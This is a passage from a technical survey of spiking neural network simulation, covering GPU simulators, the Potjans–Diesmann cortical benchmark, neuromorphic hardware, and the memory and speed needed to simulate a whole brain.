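The method described so far is time-driven for neurons, meaning that the GPU updates all of them in every step, even those that have received no input. An event-driven simulator updates a neuron only when a spike reaches it. The leaky integrate-and-fire equation has an exact solution between spikes, so the program can calculate the neuron's state at each arrival directly from its state at the previous one. If the input current outlasts the spike that caused it, the program also has to predict whether the neuron will cross its threshold between arrivals.

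Event-driven updating, which updates a neuron each time a spike arrives, saves the most work for neurons with few or quiet inputs. In the square-millimetre model, each neuron receives about 12,400 synaptic events per second, so an event-driven simulator would do more updates than a time-driven one taking 10,000 steps per second (one every 0.1 milliseconds). In the round-number brain, 3 × 10¹⁴ events per second spread over 86 billion neurons average about 3,500 per neuron. Event-driven updating would then need roughly a third as many updates as 0.1-millisecond steps, but 3.5 times as many as 1-millisecond steps.

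Event-driven simulation also fits GPUs badly. The program needs a queue to process events in order of time. On a conventional processor, Golosio and colleagues explain, adding an event to the queue and retrieving it usually takes little time compared with delivering the spike. On a GPU, both operations go through the slow global memory. Neurons that receive spikes at different times also need updates at different times, which makes it hard to fill a warp with 32 identical tasks. The simulator EDLUT therefore runs time-driven neurons on the GPU and event-driven neurons on the conventional processor. It simulates medium-sized networks in real time for tasks such as controlling a robotic arm.

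For synapses without plasticity, the event-driven approach is clearly better, and GPU simulators use it. The square-millimetre model has about 300 million synapses. Checking each one in every step would take 3 × 10¹² operations per biological second, about 3,000 times the number of events that occur.

### Arithmetic intensity

Richmond and colleagues define arithmetic intensity as the ratio of arithmetic to memory access, usually measured in operations per byte. A program with low arithmetic intensity spends most of its time moving data, so faster arithmetic units hardly speed it up.

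To process a synaptic event, a thread reads 4 bytes for the target's index, 4 for the weight and up to 4 for the delay. It then does one addition, and perhaps one more operation to find the right slot. The intensity is therefore between 1/12 and 2/8, or about 0.08 to 0.25 operations per byte. Counting the traffic for the target's input slot would lower it further.

A GPU needs far more arithmetic than this to keep its arithmetic units busy. NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, can read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second. Its ordinary arithmetic units can do 67 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, or 20 operations for each byte read. Its matrix units, which are circuits for multiplying blocks of numbers, can do about 990 trillion per second on 16-bit numbers, or nearly 300 for each byte.

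| | Operations per byte |
|---|---|
| Delivering a synaptic event | 0.08–0.25 |
| AI model, one input at a time | about 1 |
| AI model, batch of 300 inputs | just under 300 |
| Needed to keep the H100's ordinary units busy | 20 |
| Needed to keep the H100's matrix units busy | about 300 |

Spike delivery can therefore use at most about 1% of the H100's ordinary arithmetic capacity, and in this form it does not use the matrix units. CerebroSim gave similar results on different hardware. Feng and colleagues describe spike delivery as "primarily memory-bound". Each second, a node of their machine can do 120.6 trillion operations and read about 8 trillion bytes from its fastest memory, or 15 operations per byte. The simulation sustained 24.44 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 18,432 nodes, which is 1.1% of their combined peak. A computer's peak FLOP/s is therefore a poor guide to how fast it can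 simulate a spiking network.

Memory bandwidth is a better guide. At 12 bytes per event, the round-number brain needs 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bytes per biological second. About 1,100 H100s could read that much in real time. If every input slot lay outside the chip's cache, each event would also read and write a 32-byte piece, and the number of H100s needed would rise to about 6,800. These figures ignore the time for neuron updates and messages between chips, and assume the GPUs have enough memory to hold the synapses.

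A single step of a small network gives the GPU too little work to hide its delays, so even bandwidth is not the main limit. In the square-millimetre model, the synapse data for one step are about 1.2 megabytes. NVIDIA's V100, which can read 900 gigabytes per second, could in principle fetch them in 1.3 microseconds, but NeuronGPU took about 164 microseconds per step on this chip. The rest of the time is spent on neuron updates, the random background input that the model requires, scattered writes and waiting between stages.

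### Why AI models use GPUs better

An artificial neural network also has weights and sums, but it arranges them as dense matrices. A 16-bit weight takes up 2 bytes. If the GPU reads it for one input, it does one multiplication and one addition, or 1 operation per byte. If the GPU processes 300 inputs together, it can keep the weight on the chip and use it 300 times, doing 600 operations for the same 2 bytes. This is enough to keep the H100's matrix units almost fully busy.

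The advantage comes mainly from this reuse. An AI model that produces text for a single user, one word at a time, reads most of its weights for one input and is also limited by memory. Even then, it reads them in order, and the ones it will need are known in advance.

According to Biswas (2026) in *Introduction to CUDA Programming*, work that suits a GPU must split into hundreds or thousands of independent pieces, and the computing must take much longer than moving the data. Large matrix multiplications meet both conditions. Spiking networks can be split this way, but they do too little computing for the amount of data they move.

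Researchers can run many copies of a spiking network at once to give the GPU more threads. Richmond and colleagues did this to study how a simulated animal learns to choose a direction, and often averaged their results over 2,048 independent trials. Their GPU program was 5 to 42 times faster than optimised code on a conventional processor, and the speedup was largest when it ran many configurations in parallel.

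However, running copies of a network like the square-millimetre model together allows little reuse of weights. A given neuron spikes in only about one step in 3,000, so it would take about 3,000 copies with identical synapses to average one spike from that neuron per step. If the copies learn, their weights soon differ and can no longer be shared.

More complex neuron models need more calculation for each number read, which raises the arithmetic intensity. Richmond and colleagues cite a comparison of two models by Bhuiyan and others. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which calculates the flow of ions through the cell membrane, ran over 100 times faster on a GPU than on a conventional processor. The simpler Izhikevich model, which uses two short equations to imitate many firing patterns, ran 9.5 times faster. In these tests, the GPU simulated only one layer of neurons, while the conventional processor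 handled the second layer and the spikes. The results therefore show how well GPUs handle neuron updates, but not a whole network.

### GPU simulators from 2009 to 2026

Other early CUDA programs divided the work the same way. Brian, a simulator that lets users write models as equations in Python, ran the neuron updates on the GPU but left spike propagation on the conventional processor, because its developers saw too little parallelism in propagation.

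Nageswaran, Dutt and colleagues (2009), in *Efficient Simulation of Large-Scale Spiking Neural Networks Using CUDA Graphics Processors*, ran a complete network on one GPU, a GTX 280 with 1 gigabyte of memory. The largest network they report had 100,000 Izhikevich neurons and 50 million synapses, which left at most about 20 bytes for each synapse. At an average firing rate of 7 spikes per second, the GPU was up to 26 times faster than a conventional processor. With 10 million synapses, the simulation ran 1.5 times slower than real time. A second paper by the group, *A configurable simulation environment* (2009), describes a version with plasticity and variable delays.

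Fidjeland and Shanahan of Imperial College London reported in *Accelerated simulation of spiking neural networks using GPUs* (2010) that their simulator NeMo could deliver 550 million spikes per second on one GPU, counting each arrival at a synapse separately. That is enough to simulate 55,000 neurons in real time if each has 1,000 synapses and fires 10 times per second. The square-millimetre model has only 40% more neurons, but it produces 960 million of these synaptic events per second because each neuron has several times as many synapses.

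GeNN writes CUDA code for each model from a user's description of its neurons and synapses. This spares neuroscientists most of the work of fitting a program to the hardware, but they have to generate and compile the code again whenever they change the model's structure. In 2018, Knight and Nowotny used GeNN to run the full square-millimetre model on a single GPU. The fastest GPU they tested ran it at about half of biological speed.

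NeuronGPU followed in 2021. It later became NEST GPU, a companion to NEST, which is a widely used simulator for conventional processors. Its Python commands closely resemble NEST's, so researchers can move a model to a GPU with few changes. It also handles more demanding neuron models. Golosio and colleagues simulated a million neurons with a billion connections on a single GPU, about 30 times faster than NEST on the processor of the same PC, but about 70 times slower than real time.

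Researchers can now use most of these tools without knowing CUDA. *PyGeNN* lets them use GeNN from Python, and *Brian2CUDA* runs models written for Brian on GPUs. CARLsim, a GPU simulator from the same university as Nageswaran's group, has reached version 6. The Hippocampome project uses it to simulate the rodent hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. A full-scale model has millions of neurons and requires several GPUs, according to *Hippocampome.org 2.0 is a knowledge base enabling data-driven spiking neural network simulations*.

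Newer software is also designed to run on more than one type of chip. *A Unified Intermediate Representation and Execution Architecture* (Li, October 2026) presents brian2-atlas, which keeps Brian's way of describing models and runs them on NVIDIA and Apple GPUs, conventional processors and clusters, though not every model works on every target. In one test, a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory ran a model with 298.9 million synapses, about as many as in the square millimetre of cortex. Li does not claim that the software is faster than NEST.

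## Speed on one square millimetre of cortex

The standard speed test for spiking simulators is a model of one square millimetre of cortex, usually called the Potjans–Diesmann model after Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann, who published it in 2014. At first, computers took several minutes to simulate one second of its activity. By 2023, a gaming graphics card took about a quarter of a second. In October 2026, a team using four AI chips reported a time of 44 milliseconds.

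### Why this model became the benchmark

The model has four layers, each with a group of excitatory neurons, whose spikes make their targets more likely to fire, and a group of inhibitory neurons, whose spikes make their targets less likely to fire. All the neurons follow the same leaky integrate-and-fire equation. The simulator draws about 300 million synapses at random, using a table of 64 connection probabilities, one for each pairing of a sending and a receiving group. The whole description fits into fewer than 400 lines of Python, as Plesser, Davison and colleagues note in *Building on models* (2025).

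Potjans and Diesmann chose one square millimetre because a patch of that size contains most of a neuron's local synapses. According to Plesser and colleagues, the local network beneath a square millimetre also hardly changed from mouse to human, although brain volume grew about a thousandfold, and it is similar in areas for vision, hearing and touch.

Earlier models gave each neuron fewer synapses than it has in the brain, which can distort the network's activity. The Potjans–Diesmann model has the natural density, averaging 3,880 synapses per neuron, and a background input replaces the signals from outside the patch. This density also makes the results more useful for estimating larger networks, because neurons in a larger piece of cortex do not have proportionally more synapses, and the work therefore grows mainly with the number of neurons.

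Computational neuroscientists rarely build on one another's models, but by March 2024, 52 peer-reviewed studies had used this one. Engineers adopted it too, partly because they could check whether a new machine was simulating it correctly. A less accurate simulation takes less computing, so a speed comparison means little unless every simulator meets the same standard of accuracy.

Two correct simulations will not produce identical spikes, because the wiring is random and small rounding differences grow. Senk and colleagues therefore recommend simulating 15 minutes of activity and comparing three distributions with those from a trusted simulator: how often each neuron fires, how irregular the gaps between its spikes are, and how closely the spike counts of different neurons rise and fall together. The speed measurement needs at least 10 seconds of simulated activity.

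The check greatly changed one of the first results. SpiNNaker, a University of Manchester computer designed for spiking networks, runs in real time with steps of 1 millisecond. A 2018 study showed that the model needs steps of 0.1 milliseconds to behave correctly, and with these steps SpiNNaker ran 20 times slower than real time.

### Results from 2018 to 2023

Senk and colleagues collected and compared the published results. The table below gives the fastest runs on each kind of hardware and the energy used per synaptic event, in nanojoules (billionths of a joule). An FPGA is a chip whose circuits the user can rearrange after manufacture.

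| Year | Hardware | Real-time factor | Energy per event (nJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 12 computers with two conventional processors each | 2.465 | 9,941 |
| 2018 | One Tesla V100 GPU | 1.838 | 470 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 1.0 | 601 |
| 2021 | One RTX 2080 Ti GPU | 1.055 | 250 |
| 2021 | One Titan RTX GPU | 0.7 | not reported |
| 2022 | One computer with two conventional processors | 0.67 | 330 |
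| 2022 | Two such computers | 0.53 | 480 |
| 2022 | 345 FPGAs in an IBM machine | 0.25 | 284 |
| 2023 | One RTX 4090 GPU | 0.272 | 74 |
| 2023 | 35 FPGAs | 0.05 | 48 |

The fastest type of hardware changed several times. A GPU was fastest in 2018, SpiNNaker overtook it in 2019, and another GPU then became the first machine to run the model faster than real time. Conventional processors beat that result in 2022, and the same year IBM's 345 FPGAs took less than half as long as those processors. A single RTX 4090 nearly matched IBM's FPGAs a year later, but a new system with 35 FPGAs was five times faster still.

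Small differences in the table mean little, because the tests were not identical. The GPUs and IBM's FPGAs generated random background spikes for every neuron, while the conventional processors and the 35 FPGAs used a constant current, which takes less computing. SpiNNaker reached real time with either input. The overall improvement is much larger than these differences. Between 2018 and 2023, the lowest energy per event fell about tenfold and the best speed rose by a factor of 37.

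### Why each kind of hardware gained

GPUs and conventional processors gained speed mainly from smaller transistors. Manufacturers label each generation of chips with a length in nanometres, and halving that length makes room for about four times as many transistors in the same area. If a simulator can use all the extra transistors, its real-time factor should fall in proportion to the square of that length. Senk and colleagues found that the results for GPUs and conventional processors roughly follow this rule. The V100 is a 12-nanometre chip and the RTX 4090 is a 5-nanometre chip, so the rule predicts a speed-up of (12/5)², or 5.8. The measured speed-up was 6.8, although part of it came from five years of software improvements.

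Newer conventional processors also removed much of the traffic between computers. The 2018 run spread the network over 12 machines, while the 2022 run used one machine with 128 cores. The developers of NEST, the simulator used in both studies, reduced how often threads had to wait for one another.

SpiNNaker's twentyfold improvement came entirely from changes to the model setup and the software, on chips with an old 130-nanometre design. The developers divided the work of delivering spikes among more cores. They also chose better starting voltages, because the original voltages made too many neurons fire in the first step and overloaded the machine. The improved version ran for 12 hours and finished every 0.1-millisecond step within 0.1 milliseconds.

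The 35 FPGAs form a system called neuroAIx, built at RWTH Aachen University. Its designers made separate dedicated circuits for updating neurons and for fetching synapse data from memory before it is needed. They also added direct links between distant chips, so that a spike passes through fewer chips. These 28-nanometre FPGAs are much older technology than the RTX 4090, so their speed advantage comes from the design. However, a new type of neuron may require new circuits.

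At a real-time factor of 0.05, neuroAIx takes 5 microseconds per step. GeNN in its current form cannot reach this speed on GPUs. According to Senk and colleagues, it starts four kernels per step for this model, and starting each one takes at least 2.5 microseconds. The kernel starts alone therefore take at least 10 microseconds per step, which keeps the real-time factor from falling below about 0.1. They consider a factor of 0.01 plausible for FPGAs and SpiNNaker-type designs with newer manufacturing, but expect conventional chips to have difficulty reaching even 0.1 without better algorithms.

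### How neuromorphic hardware differs

SpiNNaker is neuromorphic hardware, meaning that its chips are designed for spiking networks. Most neuromorphic chips place a small memory beside each core, so the core can read its synapses without waiting for a large shared memory. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) describes SpiNNaker's successor, which has 152 cores with 128 kilobytes of memory each.

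SpiNNaker2 sends each spike as a message of only 40 bits, most of which hold a number that identifies the sender. A router on each chip looks up this number in a table and passes the message to some of the chip's cores and to neighbouring chips. If a neuron has targets on many chips, one message travels along the shared part of the route, and routers copy it only where the paths separate.

The cores do most of their work in response to events. Hardware places incoming spikes in a queue without interrupting the core. At the start of each step, a timer wakes the core, which delivers the queued spikes, updates its neurons and goes back to sleep. The chip uses about 0.24 watts with all its cores asleep in low-power mode and 1.25 watts when they run a standard test program at full speed. A quiet network therefore saves energy, although the cores still update every neuron in every step.

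With 1-millisecond steps, one SpiNNaker2 chip can simulate more than 150,000 neurons and deliver 1.8 billion synaptic events per second. This is nearly twice the number of events that the Potjans–Diesmann model produces, but the model would not fit in the memory of the chip's cores. Divided among 150,000 neurons, that memory provides about 130 bytes per neuron, including space for the program, while a neuron with 3,880 synapses needs about 27,000 bytes if each synapse takes up seven. The chip can connect to external memory, but its software for spiking networks does not yet use it.

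Dresden University of Technology has connected 35,000 of these chips in a machine with over five million cores, which started operating in April 2025, according to EBRAINS's *Brain-Tech in action*. The abstract of a NEST Conference keynote, *The SpiNNaker2 neuromorphic system for large-scale brain simulation and energy-efficient AI* (2025), says the machine can simulate up to 5 billion neurons in real time. That is about 150,000 neurons on each of the 35,000 chips, so the figure is probably for neurons with far fewer synapses than those in cortex, unless the machine uses external memory.

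#### BrainScaleS

BrainScaleS, a system from Heidelberg University, uses an analogue circuit for each model neuron instead of calculating the neuron equation. Its voltage changes in the same way as the voltage in the model. All the circuits operate at once, without time steps, about 10,000 times faster than biology. At this speed, a day of brain activity would take less than nine seconds.

The disadvantage is that the network has to fit the circuits. The first version of the hardware has 384 chips on one silicon wafer, with 43 million synapses, about a seventh of what the Potjans–Diesmann model requires. In 2025, a Heidelberg team ran a version of the model that had fewer neurons and synapses and modelled the synapses differently, so Senk and colleagues left the result out of their comparison. Each chip in the newer BrainScaleS-2 has 131,072 synapses, so the full model would need more than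 2,000 chips.

On BrainScaleS, the reduced network used at most 12 nanojoules per synaptic event. Senk and colleagues cite estimates of 19 to 760 femtojoules (millionths of a nanojoule) for the brain. The upper limit for BrainScaleS is therefore about 16,000 times the high estimate for the brain and about 630,000 times the low one.

### Machines with a billion neurons

Two neuromorphic machines have more than a billion neurons each. Intel built Hala Point from 1,152 of its Loihi 2 chips and delivered it to Sandia National Laboratories in the United States (Intel, 2024). Darwin Monkey, at Zhejiang University in China, has 960 chips and supports over 2 billion neurons, close to the number in a macaque's brain. insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025) reports that Darwin Monkey has more than 100 billion synapses.

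| | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potjans–Diesmann model | 77,000 | 300 million | 3,880 |
| Hala Point | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | 111 |
| Darwin Monkey | over 2 billion | over 100 billion | about 50 |

At 3,880 synapses per neuron, Hala Point could hold about 33 million neurons and Darwin Monkey about 26 million, so their headline figures are a poor measure of how much cortex they could simulate. Intel acknowledges that Hala Point "is not intended for neuroscience modeling". Zhejiang University reports that Darwin Monkey can simulate the brains of worms, zebrafish, mice and macaques "at different neuron scales", but its account does not give the simulations' speed or number of synapses.

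Both machines use little power for their size. Hala Point draws at most 2,600 watts, and Darwin Monkey typically draws about 2,000. Intel states that Hala Point can process 380 trillion synapses per second. If each of these counted as a synaptic event, the machine would exceed the round-number brain's 300 trillion events per second, but it can store only about a thousandth of that brain's synapses.

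#### A fly's brain on twelve chips

A test with real wiring shows how quickly small memories fill up. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) ran a network with the connections of an entire adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They combined synapses that link the same two neurons, which reduced the total to 15 million connections.

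A few of the fly's neurons receive input from more than 10,000 others, too many for the 128 kilobytes of synapse memory in a Loihi 2 core. Wang and colleagues made connections with the same target and weight share one entry. This cut the largest number of entries for one neuron from 10,356 to 165, and the network fitted onto 12 chips. But each neuron has to send a separate message for each of its connections, and the method works only while the weights stay fixed, so the network cannot learn.

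In one experiment, the team stimulated about 20 neurons that respond to sugar. Only 0.3% of the network's neurons became active, and the chips ran 19 times faster than real time. They slowed down as activity increased, with a real-time factor of 0.95 when every neuron fired 5 times per second and 1.75 at 10 spikes per second. Brian 2, a simulator for conventional processors, took 4.4 seconds for the sugar experiment and 11.5 seconds for the network with 10 spikes per second, so Loihi's speed advantage fell from about 80-fold to less than 7-fold.

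At 10 spikes per second, the 12 Loihi 2 chips delivered about 86 million events per second of computing time. A single RTX 4090 delivers about 40 times as many in the Potjans–Diesmann model. The networks differ and Loihi 2 uses far less power, but the comparison suggests that event-driven hardware gains its speed mainly when most neurons are silent.

### AI chips with memory in every core

Some chips designed for AI also place memory beside each processor. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, used four chips from the British company Graphcore. Each chip has 1,472 cores with 624 kilobytes of memory each, or about 0.9 gigabytes per chip. A core can read any address in its own memory in six clock cycles, so reading scattered addresses takes no longer than reading them in order.

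The difficulty is getting each spike to the cores that need it. Schöfmann and colleagues arranged the 5,888 cores in a grid of 16 rows and 368 columns. They assigned every neuron to one row as a sender and to one column as a receiver. Each core stores only the synapses from the senders in its row to the receivers in its column. A time step works as follows:

1. Every core updates its own neurons.
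2. The cores in each row combine their spikes into one list.
3. Every core in the row receives this list, looks up the synapses it stores for those senders and adds their weights to its own copy of the column's input slots.
4. The 16 cores in each column add their copies together, which gives every neuron its total input.

Separate copies prevent two cores from writing to the same slot at once. Within a core, each thread handles different target neurons, so the program needs no atomic operations.

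The four chips ran the full model 22.7 times faster than real time, which is 11% faster than neuroAIx. A day of activity in this patch of cortex would take about an hour to simulate. Eight chips were slower than four, at 15.6 times real time, because the extra communication took more time than the extra cores saved. Uneven work also limits the speed, because all the threads have to wait for the busiest one. An average thread handles 2.7 synaptic events per step, but Schöfmann and colleagues estimate that the busiest handles about 18.

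The simulation used 13 nanojoules per event, counting only the Graphcore chips. The 48 nanojoules for neuroAIx include external memory and other parts of the boards, so the real difference in energy is probably smaller than it appears. The Graphcore chips have a clearer advantage in flexibility, because adding a new neuron model means recompiling software, which takes seconds, instead of designing new circuits.

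### The chip that was 478 times faster

A chip can also be much faster at a brain-related task without simulating any neurons. In July 2026, *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* (Chik, 2026) reported on a chip from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which the university announced in *PKU-led research team develops world’s first chip matching speed of human brain* (Peking University, 2026).

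The 478-fold figure applies to reconstructing the folded surface of the brain as a three-dimensional mesh, which is useful in medical imaging and surgery. The chip runs a neural network inside a differential equation that describes how a surface changes shape. It solves the equation in small steps and adjusts their size to keep the error low. Special memory cells do part of the arithmetic, which reduces data movement.

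The underlying paper, *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (2026), reports speeds 50 to 478 times that of NVIDIA's A100 GPU, based on hardware measurements and simulations. The design was also 4 to 36 times faster than other specialised chips. None of these tests involved spikes or synaptic events, so the results cannot be compared with those for the Potjans–Diesmann model.

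### How many graphics cards a brain would need

The benchmark gives a rough estimate for the whole brain. The RTX 4090 processes the model's 960 million synaptic events in 0.272 seconds, or about 3.5 billion events per second. Simulating a whole brain in real time, at a round 3 × 10¹⁴ events per second, would take about 85,000 cards. With the model's firing rate of 3.2 spikes per second instead of 3, it would take roughly 90,000. At 74 nanojoules per event, the machine would use about 24 megawatts, compared with about 20 watts for a human brain.

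This estimate assumes that communication between the cards takes no time. In practice, the cards would have to exchange spikes and wait for one another many times per second.

It also assumes that a card is equally efficient with a larger network, though the card may well be more efficient. At 12 bytes per event, the benchmark uses only about 4% of the RTX 4090's memory bandwidth, and starting kernels takes a good part of each 27-microsecond step. A larger network would give the card more work per kernel, so fewer cards might be enough.

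Counting neurons instead of events gives a higher estimate than 90,000 cards. At its measured speed, one card could update about 284,000 neurons in real time, so 86 billion neurons would require about 300,000 cards. The estimate is higher because the rounded figures for the brain work out to only about 1,200 synapses per neuron, less than a third as many as in the benchmark. It is probably too high, since updating neurons takes up only part of each step. The estimate of 90,000 cards is therefore best read as an order of magnitude.

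Memory limits the Graphcore chips more than speed does. Each of the four delivers about 5.4 billion events per second, so about 55,000 chips would be fast enough to simulate the round-number brain. But Schöfmann and colleagues use seven bytes per synapse, so 10¹⁴ synapses would fill the memory of nearly 780,000 chips.

### What a small benchmark cannot show

The synapses in the Potjans–Diesmann model never change, so the results are weak evidence of how fast a learning network would run. A learning network has to update its weights as well as read them, and it needs a separate weight for every synapse. The accuracy checks do not test whether a simulation keeps separate weights, since Senk and colleagues report that the statistics stay the same if a single average weight replaces the individual weights of each group. IBM's FPGAs recalculated the synapses from random-number seeds whenever they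 were needed, instead of storing them.

The checks also cannot show that the model works like real cortex, because they compare one simulator with another. Matching results show only that both solve the same equations. The model has one type of inhibitory neuron, while real cortex has several, and it performs no task that researchers could use to judge it.

The published speeds leave out the time needed to build the network, which is a little over two minutes on the Graphcore chips. The chips could simulate about 50 minutes of activity in that time. Researchers who run one long simulation will hardly notice the delay, but it matters to those who try out hundreds of different networks for a few seconds each.

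Larger networks have been much slower so far. A model of 32 areas of the macaque's visual cortex, with an adapted version of the Potjans–Diesmann network in each area, runs on both conventional processors and GPUs, but Senk and colleagues describe its speed as far from real time. The benchmark is a poor guide to the speed of larger networks because its 300 million synapses fit on a single graphics card. The round-number brain has more than 300,000 times as many synapses.

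## Storing a hundred trillion synapses

A simulation takes longer on a slow computer, but it can't run at all on one with too little memory unless the program stores less.

Storing a round figure of 10¹⁴ synapses at 8 to 12 bytes each takes 0.8 to 1.2 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The neurons add only about 1% to that, even at 100 bytes each.

An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory. At 12 bytes per synapse, storing a hundred trillion synapses would take 15,000 H100s. About 1,100 could read the synapse data fast enough for a real-time simulation, but they could hold only 7% of it.

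Smaller brains are much easier to store. The fruit fly network that ran on Loihi 2 has 15 million combined connections, which would take up 180 megabytes on an ordinary graphics card. *Larger GPU-accelerated brain simulations with procedural connectivity* (Knight and Nowotny, 2020) puts a mouse brain at around 10¹² synapses. Storing them would take 12 terabytes, the memory of 150 H100s.

### What a simulator uses in practice

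The 12-byte estimate leaves out the tables a program needs to find the right synapses when a spike arrives. In 2025, Golosio and colleagues tested NEST GPU on Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer with A100 GPUs. They placed 225,000 neurons and 2.53 billion synapses on each 64-gigabyte GPU, or 25.3 bytes of memory per synapse, about twice the 12-byte estimate.

Golosio and colleagues kept some of that memory in reserve so that the network would still fit if it filled all of Leonardo. They also tested 3.8 billion synapses per GPU, which leaves at most 17 bytes for each synapse.

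Larger machines need the reserve because each GPU keeps a table of the neurons on other GPUs that send spikes to it. With 128 GPUs, the test network has 28.8 million neurons, and each has an average of 88 synapses on every GPU, so one table entry serves many synapses. On all 13,824 of Leonardo's GPUs, the network would have 3.1 billion neurons, and each would average less than one synapse per GPU. Because the wiring is random, every GPU would receive spikes from about 1.7 billion different neurons, and its table would be about two thirds as long as its list of synapses.

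NEST GPU can move part of these tables to the memory of the conventional processors, but this slows both construction and simulation. Construction also needs temporary memory, so a network may fail to build even though the finished version would fit. Better data structures can also reduce memory use. *Multi-GPU SNN Simulation with Static Load Balancing* (2021) presents a simulator called Spice, which needs half as much memory as NeuronGPU, the forerunner of NEST GPU, to record which neurons a synapse connects. The paper concludes that this allows networks without plasticity to be twice as large.

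The largest network that Golosio and colleagues ran had 2.59 trillion synapses on 1,024 GPUs. To estimate how much memory larger networks would need, they had four GPUs build their shares of a network as if the rest existed. They calculated that all of Leonardo could hold 35 trillion synapses, and that JUPITER, a newer supercomputer in Germany, could hold 10¹⁴ synapses and 20 billion neurons, about as many as the human cortex. JUPITER has roughly 24,000 GPUs with 96 gigabytes each, or about 23 bytes per synapse, so the network would only just fit.

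| | Memory | Synapses at 12 bytes | Synapses at 25.3 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 24 gigabytes | 2 billion | 0.95 billion |
| A100 (Leonardo) | 64 gigabytes | 5.3 billion | 2.53 billion |
| JUPITER, GPUs only | 2.3 petabytes | 190 trillion | 91 trillion |
| El Capitan | 5.4 petabytes | 450 trillion | 213 trillion |

El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has enough memory to store a hundred trillion synapses at either 12 or 25.3 bytes each. With the higher published estimate of 3.6 × 10¹⁴ synapses, the network would still fit at 12 bytes per synapse, which requires 4.3 petabytes, but not at 25.3 bytes, which requires 9.1 petabytes.

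### Memory has grown more slowly than arithmetic

Japan's Earth Simulator, the world's fastest computer until 2004, had 10 terabytes of memory and could do at most 41 trillion operations per second. El Capitan reached 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations per second on the standard benchmark in 2024. Between the two machines, processing speed grew about 42,400-fold and memory about 540-fold, so relative to its speed, El Capitan has only about one eightieth as much memory as the Earth Simulator had.

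Brain simulation benefits from only part of this growth. At 12 bytes per synapse, the Earth Simulator could have stored about 800 billion synapses, somewhat fewer than a mouse has. El Capitan can store 540 times as many. In 2018, before any machine of El Capitan's class existed, the Japanese research institute RIKEN named memory as a major challenge for simulating a human brain on such machines. Zanichelli and colleagues (2025) consider memory capacity and the bandwidth between chips to be the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains, ahead of processing power.

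### Regenerating synapses from a seed

Since arithmetic is plentiful and memory is scarce, a program can calculate synapses when it needs them instead of storing them, a method called procedural connectivity. It works because modelers draw the connections in most large networks at random from a rule, and a computer's random numbers come from a fixed formula. A generator that starts from the same number, called a seed, always produces the same sequence, so the program can recreate the same synapses each time.

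Suppose a neuron connects to each of 10,000 possible targets with a probability of 10%. When neuron 4,071 fires, the program does the following:

1. It combines the network's seed with the number 4,071 and starts the random-number generator from the result.
2. It draws a random number and uses it to calculate the gap to the first target. If the gap is 7, the first target is neuron 7.
3. It draws the weight of this synapse, and the delay if delays vary, and adds the weight to the right input slot of neuron 7.
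4. It draws the next gap and continues. Gaps of 3 and 16 lead to neurons 10 and 26. After about 1,000 synapses, it has passed neuron 10,000 and stops.
5. It discards everything it has drawn. The next time neuron 4,071 fires, the generator starts from the same number and produces the same targets with the same weights.

Drawing gaps saves time. If the program tested each possible target separately, it would need 10,000 random numbers to find 1,000 synapses. GeNN's documentation page *class InitSparseConnectivitySnippet::FixedProbability* explains how to draw the gap directly. For a connection probability p and a random number u between 0 and 1, the formula is:

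gap = 1 + ⌊ln u / ln(1 − p)⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. When p is 0.1, a u of 0.5 gives a gap of 7, and the average gap is 10. Calculating the logarithm takes a fairly large amount of computation on both conventional processors and GPUs, according to *A differentiable brain simulator bridging brain simulation and brain-inspired computing* (2023).

The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich pioneered the method in 2005, but computers at the time were too slow for it to catch on, according to Bio-IT World's *Desktop PCs Supercharged to Rival Pricey Supercomputers* (2021). GPUs suit it much better. Delivering spikes from stored synapses leaves nearly all of a GPU's arithmetic capacity idle, while regenerating the synapses uses some of that capacity and removes most of the memory reads.

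### A macaque's visual cortex on one graphics card

Knight and Nowotny added procedural connectivity to GeNN and tested it on the 32-area model of the macaque visual cortex, which has 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. In an abstract for the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2020), they give 32 bits, or 4 bytes, as the usual minimum for storing a synapse. At that size, the model's synapses would take up 97 gigabytes, while the card they used, which NVIDIA identifies as a Titan RTX, has 24 gigabytes of memory.

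With regenerated synapses, the whole model ran on this one card, and its activity matched earlier results from a supercomputer. *Supercomputer in your bedroom* (Vowles, 2021) reports that the card took six minutes to set up the model, then 7.7 to 8.4 minutes to simulate each second of biological time, depending on how active the network was. In 2018, one rack of an IBM Blue Gene/Q, with over 1,000 nodes, had taken about 12 minutes for the same task. The card was up to 35% faster and used about a tenth of the energy.

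The Blue Gene/Q was an old design by then, and newer machines soon ran the same model much faster with stored synapses. Tiddia, Golosio and colleagues (2022) measured two versions of the model in *Fast Simulation of a Multi-Area Spiking Network Model of Macaque Cortex*. In the ground-state version, activity is steady and the areas hardly influence one another. In the metastable version, stronger connections between areas produce activity closer to that of a lightly anaesthetised monkey.

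| Hardware | Synapses | Real-time factor, ground state | Real-time factor, metastable state |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Titan RTX | regenerated | 462 | 504 |
| 32 computers with conventional processors | stored | 15.6 | 47.9 |
| 32 V100 GPUs | stored | 6.5 | 15.3 |

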